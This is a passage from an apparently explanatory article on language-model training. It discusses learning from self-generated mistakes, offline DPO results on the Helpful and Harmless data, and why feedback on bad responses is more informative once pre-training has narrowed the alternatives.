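A model that writes its own responses during training also practices continuing from its own mistakes. This practice helped in Ranzato and colleagues' translation experiment, even without a reward. Swamy and colleagues doubt that it explains much in chat models, because a model that can't delete what it has written has little chance to recover from an error.

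### Learning from bad responses

Results from He and colleagues on the Helpful and Harmless data give some support to the claim about bad responses. They had fine-tuned the starting model on the dataset's preferred responses, so offline DPO mainly added the contrast with the rejected ones. GPT-5.2 then chose the DPO model's responses 84% of the time. Some of that gain may come from extra training, and a model fine-tuned for longer on the preferred responses alone would have been a useful comparison.

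A model learns more from a bad response when fewer alternatives remain. If it is choosing between two equally likely tokens and training rules one out, the probability of the other doubles. If it is choosing among 32,000 equally likely tokens, ruling one out raises the probability of each of the others by only about 0.003%. Feedback on bad responses is therefore much more informative after pre-training has removed most of the alternatives. On this point, the exploration account depends on the narrow-search account.

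Ruling out whole responses still does little to help training find a good one that is very rare. If training eliminated the two most common responses in the four-response example and left the relative probabilities of the other two unchanged, the best response would appear only about once in 50 billion attempts.
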